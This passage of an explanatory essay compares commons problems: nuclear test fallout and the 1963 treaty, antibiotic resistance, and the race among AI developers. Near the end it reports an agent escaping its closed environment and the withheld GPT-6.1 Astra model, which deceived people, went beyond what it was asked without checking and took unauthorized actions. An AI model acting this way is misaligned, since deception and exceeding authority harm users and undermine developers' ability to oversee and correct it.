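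Later researchers mostly started from the collective dose, which is the average dose multiplied by the number of people who receive it. UNSCEAR put this at about 30 million person-sieverts for all the tests, including 26 million from carbon-14. *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (von Hippel, 2022) uses the carbon-14 figure to check Sakharov's work. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER, 1991) had earlier worked with a physicians' group to estimate deaths from cancer alone. *Is it Safe?* (Casey-Maslen and Østern, 2025), a study for the charity Norwegian People's Aid, reviews that estimate and one from SCOPE 59, an international scientific study, then gives its own.

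| Estimate | Tests included | Harm counted | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakharov, 1958 | 50 megatons | Serious harm of all kinds | 500,000 |
| IEER, 1991 | All | Cancer deaths by 2000 | 430,000 |
| IEER, 1991 | All | Cancer deaths over all time | 2.4 million |
| SCOPE 59, about 2000 | All | Cancer deaths over 10,000 years | 1.5 million |
| Von Hippel, 2022 | All | Serious harm from carbon-14 | 1.3–5.2 million |
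| Casey-Maslen and Østern, 2025 | All | Cancer deaths over all time | At least 2 million |

Scaled up to 440 megatons, Sakharov's figure for carbon-14 alone becomes about 3 million, near the middle of von Hippel's range. The agreement is partly luck, because Sakharov assumed three times as many future people as UNSCEAR did but a much lower risk of cancer per sievert.

The estimates of cancer deaths differ mainly in the risk they assume per sievert and the period they cover. IEER's figures imply that each sievert gives a person about an 8% chance of a fatal cancer. At 5%, the same collective dose would cause about 1.5 million deaths instead of 2.4 million. SCOPE 59 stopped at 10,000 years, when about 30% of the carbon-14 will remain. Extending its estimate over all time gives roughly the same total as the 2025 study, 2 million.

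AFP's *'They poisoned us'* (2026) reports at least four million premature deaths, citing the same study. The figure is higher because Casey-Maslen and Østern expect about as many deaths from heart disease and strokes as from cancer. They also describe a much higher estimate by Alfred Körblein, who compared infant mortality with its long-term trend and found more than 1.1 million excess infant deaths in the United States and five European countries. This evidence is weaker because anything else that slowed the fall in infant mortality in those years would look like an effect of fallout. Körblein also urged caution.

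All the estimates in the table depend on the assumption that even tiny doses cause harm in proportion to their size. In 2012, UNSCEAR advised against predicting numbers of victims by multiplying very low doses by very large populations, because the risk at such doses is very uncertain. Casey-Maslen and Østern reply that newer studies support the assumption. One followed 310,000 nuclear workers who received about one millisievert a year from their work, and found at least as much cancer per unit of dose as among survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. However, most people received far less from fallout than those workers did from their jobs. A total in the low millions is therefore a reasonable estimate, but nobody can check it by counting cases.

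Most of these deaths are also far in the future, since about 90% of the dose from carbon-14 will come after 2050. If we discounted them by 1% a year, as some economists do with climate damage, a death a thousand years from now would count about 1/20,000 as much as a death today. Sakharov gave future victims the same weight as living ones.

### What the testing countries gained

Designers used tests to learn whether a new weapon worked and to make warheads small enough for missiles. Under the private-share rule, a country had reason to test if this gain exceeded its own share of the harm. The United States had about 6% of the world's people in 1963, but its share of the harm from strontium-90 may have been nearer 10%, because more of it fell on the northern temperate zone than elsewhere. The large emitters of greenhouse gases bear similar shares of the harm from climate change.

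The gain from testing was of a different kind, because much of the value of a better weapon lay in having it when a rival did not. Suppose a test program benefits the country that runs it by 10 and harms its rival by 10, and the fallout from each program harms each country by 1. The table lists country A's result first.

| | B holds back | B tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −11, 9 |
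| **A tests** | 9, −11 | −2, −2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries test, their advantages cancel and only the fallout remains, so they would lose nothing by stopping together. Countries that stop burning coal together, by contrast, give up useful power. But a country that stops testing alone ends up 9 worse off than if it had tested too, whereas a country that stopped polluting alone in the earlier example was only 2 worse off. Rivals in an arms race therefore have more to gain from a pact than polluting countries do, but they also lose more if the other side cheats.

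The table leaves out some benefits of testing, such as helping designers make weapons less likely to explode by accident, which was good for everyone. The two sides' gains also rarely cancel exactly, since the country that is behind usually learns more from its next test.

### The moratorium and its collapse

In April 1954, a month after Castle Bravo, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Pauling later organized a petition against the tests that thousands of scientists signed. Edward Teller, the leading American advocate of the hydrogen bomb, opposed a halt, arguing that more tests would produce "clean" bombs with almost no fallout. According to von Hippel, this argument turned President Eisenhower against a ban for a time. The Soviet physicist O. I. Leipunskii pointed out that even a perfectly clean bomb would release neutrons and so make carbon-14, which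 led Sakharov to his calculation.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. They had no formal agreement to stop, so each could resume whenever it liked. France, which was not part of the arrangement, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric testing. The United States followed with underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests in April 1962.

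The collapse left the world with more fallout than before. In 1961 and 1962, the two countries' tests released 264 megatons, or 60% of the total yield of all atmospheric tests. One Soviet bomb released 50 megatons, the largest human-made explosion ever. Sakharov had urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, not to go ahead with the Soviet tests. Khrushchev answered that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

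The moratorium also showed how much a country could gain by preparing in secret. The Soviet Union had a series of tests ready when it broke the moratorium, while the United States needed months to prepare its own.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The negotiators had wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how many times a year inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors, which might be small earthquakes or underground explosions. The Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies, and the Americans feared that the Soviet Union would cheat without inspections.

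Sakharov was among those who suggested leaving underground tests out of a ban, and this time his government accepted the idea. In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It also bans underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting them. More than 100 other countries joined.

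France and China refused to join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which had no penalty for countries that stayed out. France tested in the air until 1974 and China until 1980, and together they added 31 megatons. Both were trying to catch up. Neither had a hydrogen bomb in 1963, and large bombs were difficult and expensive to test underground. France moved its tests underground after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice.

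### Why the treaty worked

One explanation is that few countries had to agree. The three that signed first had produced 409 of the 440 megatons. Barrett's simple model allows treaties of at most three countries. A treaty that small would do little about emissions, but it was enough to end most of the fallout, even without France and China. However, the same three countries had let the moratorium fail, so their small number cannot be the whole explanation.

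Atmospheric tests were also hard to hide. American aircraft had picked up debris from the first Soviet test in 1949, and either side could do the same from outside the other's borders, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Detection can reassure a country that its rival is not cheating in secret, but it cannot stop a rival willing to test openly, as the Soviet Union did when it resumed testing in 1961.

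*Health Effects*, a chapter of SCOPE 59 by Burkart, Kellerer and colleagues, credits public concern and reduced rivalry for the 1963 agreement. Von Hippel adds the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, which frightened both governments. These factors help explain why the leaders wanted an agreement, but people were already alarmed in 1958, and the heaviest testing came after that.

The option of testing underground probably made the greatest difference. It gave the weapons laboratories most of what they wanted, so the *g* in the private-share rule fell from the whole value of a test to the extra value of testing in the air. Cheap solar power has similarly reduced the gain from burning coal. Because the laboratories kept working, a country that broke the treaty would also have had a smaller head start than the Soviet Union had in 1961.

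Moving nuclear tests underground almost completely solved the fallout problem. The average dose from fallout began to decline after 1963. Some underground tests leaked, including 32 in Nevada that contaminated land outside the site, but they released far less radioactive material than atmospheric tests.

The treaty did not stop the arms race. Countries have set off 1,876 nuclear devices underground, more than three times the number of atmospheric tests, though their total yield was only 90 megatons. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. Alvarez and Mangano call the treaty the first global environmental agreement, but they also say it did not slow the buildup of weapons. When the fallout ended, the public lost its most immediate reason to object to testing.

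### Testing policy since 1963

Limits on underground tests took much longer. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap the tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The agreement stalled in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, and did not take effect until 1990.

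The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, but it is not in force. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, including the United States, which has signed but not ratified it. By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified the treaty, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). Russian officials blame the United States for the delay, though Russia withdrew its own ratification in 2023.

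Only North Korea has openly exploded a nuclear device since 1998. The large nuclear powers can now check their weapons with computer simulations and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. These methods partly substitute for underground tests, as underground tests once did for atmospheric ones. A global network of sensors makes all but the smallest explosions hard to hide.

The restraint has looked less secure since the end of October 2025, when President Trump said he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) noted that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, does this work and already tests weapons in many ways without nuclear explosions. Statements by the vice president and the secretary of defense did not clear up what Trump meant.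 Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

In *Experts*, Losey (2025) reports specialists' view that if the United States resumed full nuclear tests, other countries would follow and could catch up in nuclear knowledge. The United States has carried out more tests than any other country, so a halt by all countries preserves its lead. If the specialists are right, not testing serves American interests even without counting the harm from fallout.

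The current dispute is about very small explosions. American officials allege that China is testing in secret, possibly by "decoupling", which means exploding a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. On September 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the allegations against China.

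The Trump administration is also pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to an October report, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). Disagreement over inspections kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty's ban.

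## Antibiotic overuse

Billions of people take antibiotics, and each course can make the drugs slightly less effective for everyone else, whereas three governments could end most nuclear fallout by signing a treaty. Nobody proposes a complete ban on antibiotics like the one on atmospheric nuclear tests, because without the drugs bacterial infections would kill far more people than resistance does now.

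An antibiotic is a drug that kills bacteria or stops them from growing, and bacteria that can survive it are called resistant. Antimicrobial resistance is a broader term that also covers viruses, fungi and parasites.

### How resistance arises and spreads

Suppose a patient's gut contains a billion bacteria of one species, and a hundred of them are resistant to a certain drug. A course of the drug spares those hundred and kills all but about a hundred of the others. The resistant share rises from one in ten million to one in two, and when the survivors multiply, about half of their descendants will be resistant.

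Some bacteria become resistant through a chance mutation, such as one that alters the molecule the drug attacks. Others get a resistance gene from another bacterium. Many of these genes are on plasmids, small loops of DNA that one bacterium can copy into another, sometimes of a different species. *Carriage and Transmission of mcr-1 in Salmonella Typhimurium* examined bacteria from 5,354 samples from patients with diarrhea in southern China. It attributes the persistence of the resistance gene *mcr-1* mainly to a single family of plasmids and a single type of *Salmonella*.

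An antibiotic taken for a chest infection also reaches the bacteria in the patient's gut, throat and skin. Most of these are harmless where they live, but *E. coli* from the gut can infect the bladder or the blood. A patient who feels well may still carry resistant bacteria for months and pass them on by touch or through food and water. In hospitals, hands and equipment also spread them between patients. Someone who never took the antibiotic can therefore catch an infection that it won't cure.

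Resistant bacteria often grow more slowly or spread less easily than sensitive ones, so the sensitive bacteria can become more common again when people use less of a drug. This doesn't always happen, because some resistant bacteria grow and spread almost as well as sensitive ones. A plasmid may also carry resistance to several drugs at once, in which case using any of those drugs preserves resistance to all of them.

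### Who benefits from the drugs

A person with bacterial pneumonia may die without an antibiotic. The treatment also selects for resistance, but few people would call it overuse.

Antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause colds and flu, and they can give the patient diarrhea or an allergic reaction. *When Does Overuse of Antibiotics Become a Tragedy of the Commons?* (Porco, Gao and colleagues, 2012) cites an estimate that a third of antibiotic use in the United States is unnecessary. *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) reports a study that found persistent overuse in 72% of the countries and territories with data.

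In the private-share rule, the gain *g* from treating a cold with antibiotics is zero or less, so a well-informed patient would refuse the drug out of self-interest. Much of this use is therefore a mistake rather than a conflict between private and common interest. But a doctor often cannot tell whether bacteria are causing a cough. If there is a 5% chance that they are, a prescription seems like a precaution with little downside, and it also satisfies a patient who expects one. A quick, reliable test would remove much of this temptation.

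Farmers give antibiotics to sick animals, and also to healthy ones to prevent disease in crowded sheds or speed up growth. By most estimates, farm animals receive a greater total weight of antibiotics than people do. The farmer does benefit from faster growth, but bears almost none of the harm when resistant bacteria leave the farm in meat, manure and water. Using antibiotics to promote growth therefore fits Hardin's story better than taking them for a cold.

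### When overuse is a commons problem

Foster and Grundmann (2006), in *Do We Need to Put Society First?*, compare patients to Hardin's herdsmen, because a patient gets the whole benefit of a treatment while society shares the harm from resistance. Porco's team asked when this comparison holds, meaning when patients who each choose the amount of treatment that is best for themselves end up sicker than if they had all taken less.

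In the team's first model, a person is either healthy, infected with sensitive bacteria or infected with resistant bacteria. Each person chooses how readily to get treatment and wants to be healthy for as much time as possible. Treatment can cure a sensitive infection or turn it into a resistant one. If both kinds of infection last equally long and treatment has some chance of working, each person gains from more treatment.

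In this case, more treatment never leaves the community worse off. At worst, resistant bacteria completely replace the sensitive ones. The model assumes that resistant bacteria spread no more easily than sensitive ones, so no more people are ill than if nobody had taken the drug.

The second model adds a reason to save the drug for later. Infections start mild and may become severe, which people want to avoid, and the same drug treats both stages. Doctors always treat severe cases, so they choose only how readily to treat mild ones. In this model, resistance can do serious harm because the drug may fail once an infection is severe.

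A simplified example shows why the results vary. Suppose that treating a mild infection saves the patient three days of severe illness on average. If a resistant strain arises during the treatment, the patient suffers 100 extra days of severe illness, and the strain's spread causes 10,000 days in total among other people. If this happens in one course out of 1,000, the patient gains three days on average and loses a tenth of a day, while other people lose ten days. The patient takes the drug, and the community is worse off. If it happens in one course out of 20, the patient loses five days on average and gains only three, so a selfish patient refuses the drug, which also protects everyone else.

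The table shows what more treatment of mild infections does in the second model.

| | Resistant bacteria spread poorly | Resistant bacteria spread easily |
|---|---|---|
| **Resistance rarely arises during treatment** | Helps the patient and the community | Helps the patient, harms the community |
| **Resistance often arises during treatment** | Harms the patient, helps the community | Harms the patient and the community |

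Only the top right cell is a tragedy of the commons. In one numerical example from that cell, between 27% and 34% of people were severely ill at any time, and the share rose as the community treated more mild infections. In the bottom left cell, patients have a selfish reason to take too little of the drug, because they can benefit from lower disease levels while others take the risk of treatment. If the resistant bacteria spread almost as well as the sensitive ones, they can drive the sensitive ones out entirely, after which more treatment makes no difference.

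Porco and colleagues chose their numbers to illustrate what is possible, so their models do not show how common each outcome is. The models also assume a single drug, a population that mixes evenly and no immunity after infection. *Antibiotic Use as a Tragedy of the Commons* says that models have rarely been able to show when a tragedy occurs. It also notes that the World Health Organization (WHO) endorses repeated mass treatment in some communities. The best-known example is treatment for trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness. Still, some of the most worrying kinds of resistance seem to belong in the top right cell, because most patients catch the resistant bacteria from someone else.

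### Deaths now and in 2050

Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimated in two ways how many people resistant bacteria kill. Deaths attributable to resistance are those that would not have happened if the usual drugs had worked against the infection. Deaths associated with resistance are those that would not have happened if the patients had not been infected.

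| | 1990 | 2021 | 2050 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable to resistance | 1.06 million | 1.14 million | 1.91 million |
| Associated with resistance | 4.78 million | 4.71 million | 8.22 million |

The first row is the better measure of the harm from losing antibiotics. The attributable deaths from 2025 to 2050 add up to 39.1 million. At the 2021 rate, resistance kills about as many people in two years as cancers from all atmospheric nuclear tests may kill over thousands of years.

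Most of the forecast increase comes from a larger and older population. After adjusting for age, the attributable death rate falls from 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2022 to 12.4 in 2050. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five and rose by more than 80% among people over 70. Between 1990 and 2019, resistance became more common among dangerous bacteria, which added about 675,000 associated deaths a year, but a lower death rate from sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection, prevented about 3.1 million.

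These estimates rely on statistical models for countries with little or no data, but they were made more carefully than the older projection of 10 million deaths a year by 2050. IISD's *countries commit to increased action on antimicrobial resistance* reports that the president of the UN General Assembly was still using that projection in 2024.

WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) draws on more than 23 million confirmed infections, with 104 countries reporting for 2023. About one infection in six was resistant to antibiotics that year. CIDRAP's *WHO: Antimicrobial resistance is widespread globally and increasing* (2025) gives regional rates of one in three in Southeast Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean, one in five in Africa and one in ten in Europe. Resistance rose between 2018 and 2023 in more than 40% of the combinations of bacteria and drugs that WHO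 monitored. The rates for poorer countries may be too high, because some of these countries test only the sickest patients in large hospitals.

More recent European figures are mostly bad. The European Union had aimed to reduce resistant infections with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium, by 5%, but they rose by an estimated 72% between 2019 and 2025, according to Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026). However, bloodstream infections with resistant *Acinetobacter*, another hospital bacterium, have almost halved since peaking in 2021.

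### Many small decisions

Antibiotic use is harder to monitor than grazing in Törbel, where villagers could count each family's cows. People take tens of billions of daily doses of antibiotics a year, and nobody can trace a death in one city to a prescription in another. Just over half of countries report having systems that monitor antibiotic use and resistance, according to WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026).

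Patients, however, are not competing with one another. A woman whose neighbor takes antibiotics for a cold gains nothing by doing the same. A country that cuts unnecessary prescriptions saves money and gives its rivals no advantage, whereas a country that unilaterally stopped nuclear tests might have fallen behind. Farmers and doctors do face some competition. Farmers may lose business if they stop using antibiotics to promote growth while others continue, and doctors may lose patients by refusing prescriptions, but a national rule can bind all of them at once.

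A government also has more reason to act alone on antibiotics than on carbon dioxide. Resistant bacteria cross borders, but they spread first among people and animals nearby, so a country probably bears a larger share of the harm from its own antibiotic use than from its own emissions. The large differences between regions are consistent with this, though differences in health care and testing also contribute.

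### Promises since 2024

In September 2024, governments at the UN General Assembly pledged to cut deaths associated with resistance by 10% by 2030, from 4.95 million in 2019. They also called for $100 million in international funding, about one cent for each person in the world, to get national efforts started, according to WOAH's *World leaders commit to decisive action on antimicrobial resistance* (2024).

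Clinical Services Journal's *World leaders commit to decisive action on antimicrobial resistance* describes a further target that at least 70% of the antibiotics people use should come from WHO's Access group, whose drugs are less likely to cause resistance. Governments promised only to reduce antibiotic use in farming "meaningfully" by 2030. As with the Paris Agreement, a country that misses these targets faces no penalty.

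In May 2026, the World Health Assembly adopted a new global action plan through 2036, as Salud y Fármacos' *La Asamblea Mundial de la Salud aprueba el Plan de Acción Mundial* (2026) reports. WHO found that 173 countries now have national plans, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22% of countries say their plans are both funded and fully in use. Only 36% have a national laboratory equipped to test for the resistant bacteria and fungi that WHO selected. Ministers are due to meet in Abuja, Nigeria, from December 6 to 8, 2026, to consider a draft agreement to recommit to the 2024 goals, according to Fletcher.

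### China's colistin ban

Colistin is an old antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, so doctors save it for infections that other drugs cannot cure. Chinese farmers used to add it to animal feed to make their livestock grow faster. In 2015, scientists in China reported that a gene called *mcr-1*, carried on plasmids, made bacteria resistant to colistin. Other researchers soon found the gene in dozens of countries.

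China's agriculture ministry withdrew colistin as a feed additive in November 2016 and enforced a full ban from the end of April 2017. The table shows how often researchers found *mcr-1* before and after the ban. The first three rows come from *Antimicrobial resistance interventions in the animal sector*, the fourth from *Mobile Colistin Resistance (mcr) Gene-Containing Organisms in Poultry Sector*, and the last from *Clinical Impact of Colistin Banning in Food Animal on mcr-1-Positive Enterobacteriaceae*.

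| Samples from | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pig farms | 81% | 23% |
| Pork | 52% | 29% |
| Soil and water near slaughterhouses | 49% | 27% |
| *E. coli* from poultry | 19% | 12% |
| People in hospitals in 24 large cities | 14.3% (2016) | 6.3% (2019) |

People benefited even though the ban applied only to animals. *Prevalence of mcr-1 in Colonized Inpatients, China, 2011–2019* found that the gene became less common in hospital patients within a month of the ban. There was no comparison with a similar country that had no ban, but the ban probably caused most of the decline, given the timing and the fall in so many kinds of samples.

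The gene did not disappear, and in 2019 it was still more common in hospital patients than in 2011–2013, perhaps because China had approved colistin for human use in January 2017. *Insights on the effects of antimicrobial and heavy metal usage* suggests that other resistance genes may have helped *mcr-1* persist on some pig farms, since a drug that favors one gene on a plasmid also favors the rest. Replacing one drug with another can therefore reverse a decline in resistance. In one study of chickens, resistance genes became less common after hatcheries stopped using the antibiotic ceftiofur, then returned to their old levels or higher after they switched to two other drugs.

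The colistin ban was easier than most restrictions on antibiotics. The ministry could act through a limited number of feed and drug producers instead of persuading millions of patients. Farmers lost only some extra growth in their animals, and no sick person went without treatment.

### Deaths from too little treatment

Using fewer antibiotics can deprive a sick child of medicine, which burning less coal or testing fewer bombs does not do. Many of the countries with high rates of resistance also have too few doctors, laboratories and effective drugs. Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest death rate attributable to resistance in 2021, at 18.5 per 100,000 people, compared with 11.4 in high-income countries.

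Naghavi and colleagues estimated that countries with weaker health systems would prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050 if they raised their care for severe infections and their access to antibiotics to the standard of the world's better systems by 2030. That is more than twice the number of deaths they expect resistance to cause. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 92 million include deaths from infections that ordinary antibiotics could cure, and much of the gain would come from better hospital care. The estimate also appears to leave out any resistance that wider antibiotic use would cause. Even so, a policy that only reduced total antibiotic use could easily do more harm than good.

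The 2024 declaration calls for both less inappropriate use of antibiotics and timely access to them in all countries, as CIDRAP's *UN calls for action, accountability on antimicrobial resistance* reports. These goals can conflict. *Antibiotic resistance as a tragedy of the commons* (Giubilini, 2019) argues for a tax on antibiotic use in people. Such a tax might discourage a rich patient from taking antibiotics for a cold, but it could also stop a poor patient from buying them for pneumonia. Requiring a prescription can also keep people in a village with no doctor from getting antibiotics they need.

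Preventing infections avoids this conflict, because healthy people have no reason to take antibiotics. Among children under five, deaths attributable to resistant pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia, fell from 158,000 in 1990 to 35,100 in 2021. Naghavi's team links such declines to vaccines and cleaner water.

### New drugs

A new antibiotic can treat some infections that have become resistant to older ones. Naghavi's team estimates that if drug companies regularly released strong new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, the group that includes *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, they would prevent 11.1 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, a little over a quarter of the deaths the team attributes to resistance in those years. Nothing comparable could remove the strontium from people's bones, and removing carbon dioxide from the air is slow and expensive.

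Bacteria become resistant to new drugs too. Most antibiotics in late development are variants of existing ones, and resistance has often appeared before a drug reached the market. *Ethics and antibiotic resistance* says an advantage of the commons comparison is that it helps people see why new drugs are unlikely to solve the whole problem.

Restraint also makes new antibiotics less profitable. Doctors should keep a good new drug in reserve, so its maker sells little of it. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Britain has responded by paying companies a fixed yearly fee for certain new antibiotics, however few doses doctors prescribe.

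## The AI race beside the three cases

A drug company earns little from a good new antibiotic that doctors hold in reserve. An AI developer that holds back a new model also loses sales, and its rivals may overtake it. In this second respect, the AI race is closer to nuclear testing than to antibiotic use or greenhouse emissions, because part of the gain comes from being ahead of rivals.

### Actors, gains and harms

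Few developers can build the most capable AI models. Three American companies lead, a handful of others follow, and the American and Chinese governments can each encourage or restrain the companies in their own country. This group is closer in size to the three governments that signed the 1963 treaty than to the nearly 200 countries that emit carbon dioxide or the billions of people who take antibiotics.

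Like a power station, a new AI model earns money by giving customers something useful. It can also put its developer ahead of the others. In OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. They also credit AI with speeding up scientific discovery and the search for treatments. Countries that stopped atmospheric nuclear tests together gave up little, because their advantages largely canceled out. If AI developers all slowed down, they would keep their places in the race, but everyone would wait longer for the benefits.

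The shared harm is harder to define. A ton of carbon dioxide almost certainly adds a tiny amount of warming, whereas a new AI model mainly adds to the chance of a catastrophe. To apply the private-share rule, we can take *h* to be the increase in that chance multiplied by the damage the catastrophe would do.

Suppose that releasing a model earns its developer $1 billion and raises the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. The expected harm is $10 billion, ten times the gain. If the developer's owners bear a millionth of that harm, they lose $10,000 on average, far less than the $1 billion they gain. Owners who expected to die in the catastrophe would count their own loss as much larger.

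The added risk also depends on what rivals do. If a developer holds back but there is a 95% chance that a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, its restraint prevents only a twentieth of the expected harm, or $500 million. That is less than the $1 billion gain, so even a developer that cares about the whole world might release its model. Its rivals can reason in the same way, and each may be right about the others. An oil company can't justify its emissions this way, because each ton of carbon dioxide it adds to the air does about the same damage whoever else is emitting.

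A release can also lead rivals to cut their own safety tests short, in which case the developer has added more risk than its own model poses.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and outsiders can't estimate them well. They can test a model once a company sells access to it, but they see little of how the company trained it or uses it internally. Skipping a safety test leaves no evidence comparable to the airborne debris that revealed nuclear tests.

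### What the commons would be

Hardin's herdsmen used up grass, but what AI developers use up is less obvious. In the online forum discussion *AI development is a tragedy of the commons*, one participant compared AI developers to people overfishing a pond. Each developer makes money from more powerful AI, and together they make it more likely that someone will build an AI that nobody can stop. Another participant thought it was a stretch to treat a world without such an AI as a resource that people consume. It is hard to say how much of this resource there is, how much each new model uses up, or what would replenish it.

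This objection is strong against the fishing pond comparison but weaker against Hardin's account of pollution, in which people put something harmful into the commons. On that account, the commons would be the safety of the world's population, and developers would be adding risk to it.

The lack of a unit for measuring AI risk is still a practical difficulty. The villagers of Törbel counted cows, and governments can count tons of carbon dioxide, megatons of explosive yield and daily doses of antibiotics. Developers can count the computing power used to train a model, but they don't know how much risk each unit adds. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI favors perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure of capability. Two models with the same score could pose very different risks, depending on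 their safeguards and behavior.

Another difference raised in the forum discussion is that a more powerful AI probably helps the people who use it, up to some critical point, whereas one person's overfishing never improves anyone else's catch. The public may therefore see little reason to object until developers are close to that point.

### Rivals as a reason to go on

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its policy on the safeguards its models need. It said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge any adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards at "a level more protective", according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

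Altman described the race as a contest between political systems when he testified to the US Senate for OpenAI in 2025. He said that an American-led version of AI, built on democratic values, had to prevail over an authoritarian one. On this view, slowing down could itself be dangerous because it might let the authoritarian version prevail.

OpenAI's 2025 policy said the company might lower its safety requirements if a rival behaved badly, which implies that it would keep them if its rivals behaved well. Companies have an obvious motive for talking about rivals, since it makes going ahead sound like a duty. But if OpenAI meant this, its preferences are closer to those in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, where a developer would drop costly safeguards whatever its rivals did.

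In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on its models, days after Anthropic insisted that its safety measures made slowing down unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI had found potentially critical cybersecurity risks in its upcoming model, Astra, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company stopped some training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI used the time to better isolate its training systems and expand monitoring.

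In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent escaped its closed environment. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and Constantin reports that OpenAI now wants shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes expectations that the model would be a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help.

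On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release of its newest model, and the company confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the model had shown what OpenAI considered a high level of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this ability against the unauthorized behavior.

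A leading developer held back a strong model without any agreement that its rivals would do the same. This is evidence that competition does not always force developers to release whatever they have.

OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is weaker evidence that developers will make large sacrifices for everyone else's sake. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product, and OpenAI would have suffered much of the damage from angry customers and lawsuits. Like the local smoke from burning coal, this damage was a selfish reason to hold back. OpenAI also had less to gain from the release because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision seems to have set the company back by a matter of weeks. The September pause in training may have been a bigger sacrifice, since it could delay several future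 models at once.

Canceling a release also removes only part of the risk. *Path to Astra* warns that a model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm during development if it took actions its developers did not intend. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

### Barrett's categories and free riding

In 2016, AI Impacts applied Barrett's classification of global public goods to superintelligence (AI that vastly surpasses human abilities). It assumed that governments would lead the development of this technology, although companies led it then and still do.

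Working out how to control a superintelligence would take a single best effort, like deflecting an asteroid, because one country's solution could serve everyone. Stopping a government from using the technology only for its own country or its political allies would take mutual restraint, as a nuclear test ban does. AI Impacts expected governments to make a substantial attempt at the control problem if they were not racing. But each government would probably see another country's project as a threat to its security, and in the resulting race they might put speed ahead of safety.

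Barrett classifies preventing the emergence of drug resistance as a weakest-link problem. AI safety is also a weakest-link problem, although AI Impacts did not list it as one. A method of controlling AI protects people only if every developer that could cause a catastrophe uses it, and a developer in a hurry may not want to.

In March 2023, an open letter asked developers to stop training models stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. The philosopher Juvshik later compared AI with climate change in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*. A company that ignored the letter could get ahead of those that stopped and still benefit from any safer AI that their caution produced. Juvshik calls climate change a "particularly close parallel" because neither greenhouse gases nor the risks from AI stay in the country they come from. He points out that the UN cannot enforce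 the Paris Agreement, and he wants AI regulation backed by heavy fines and the power to shut down experiments.

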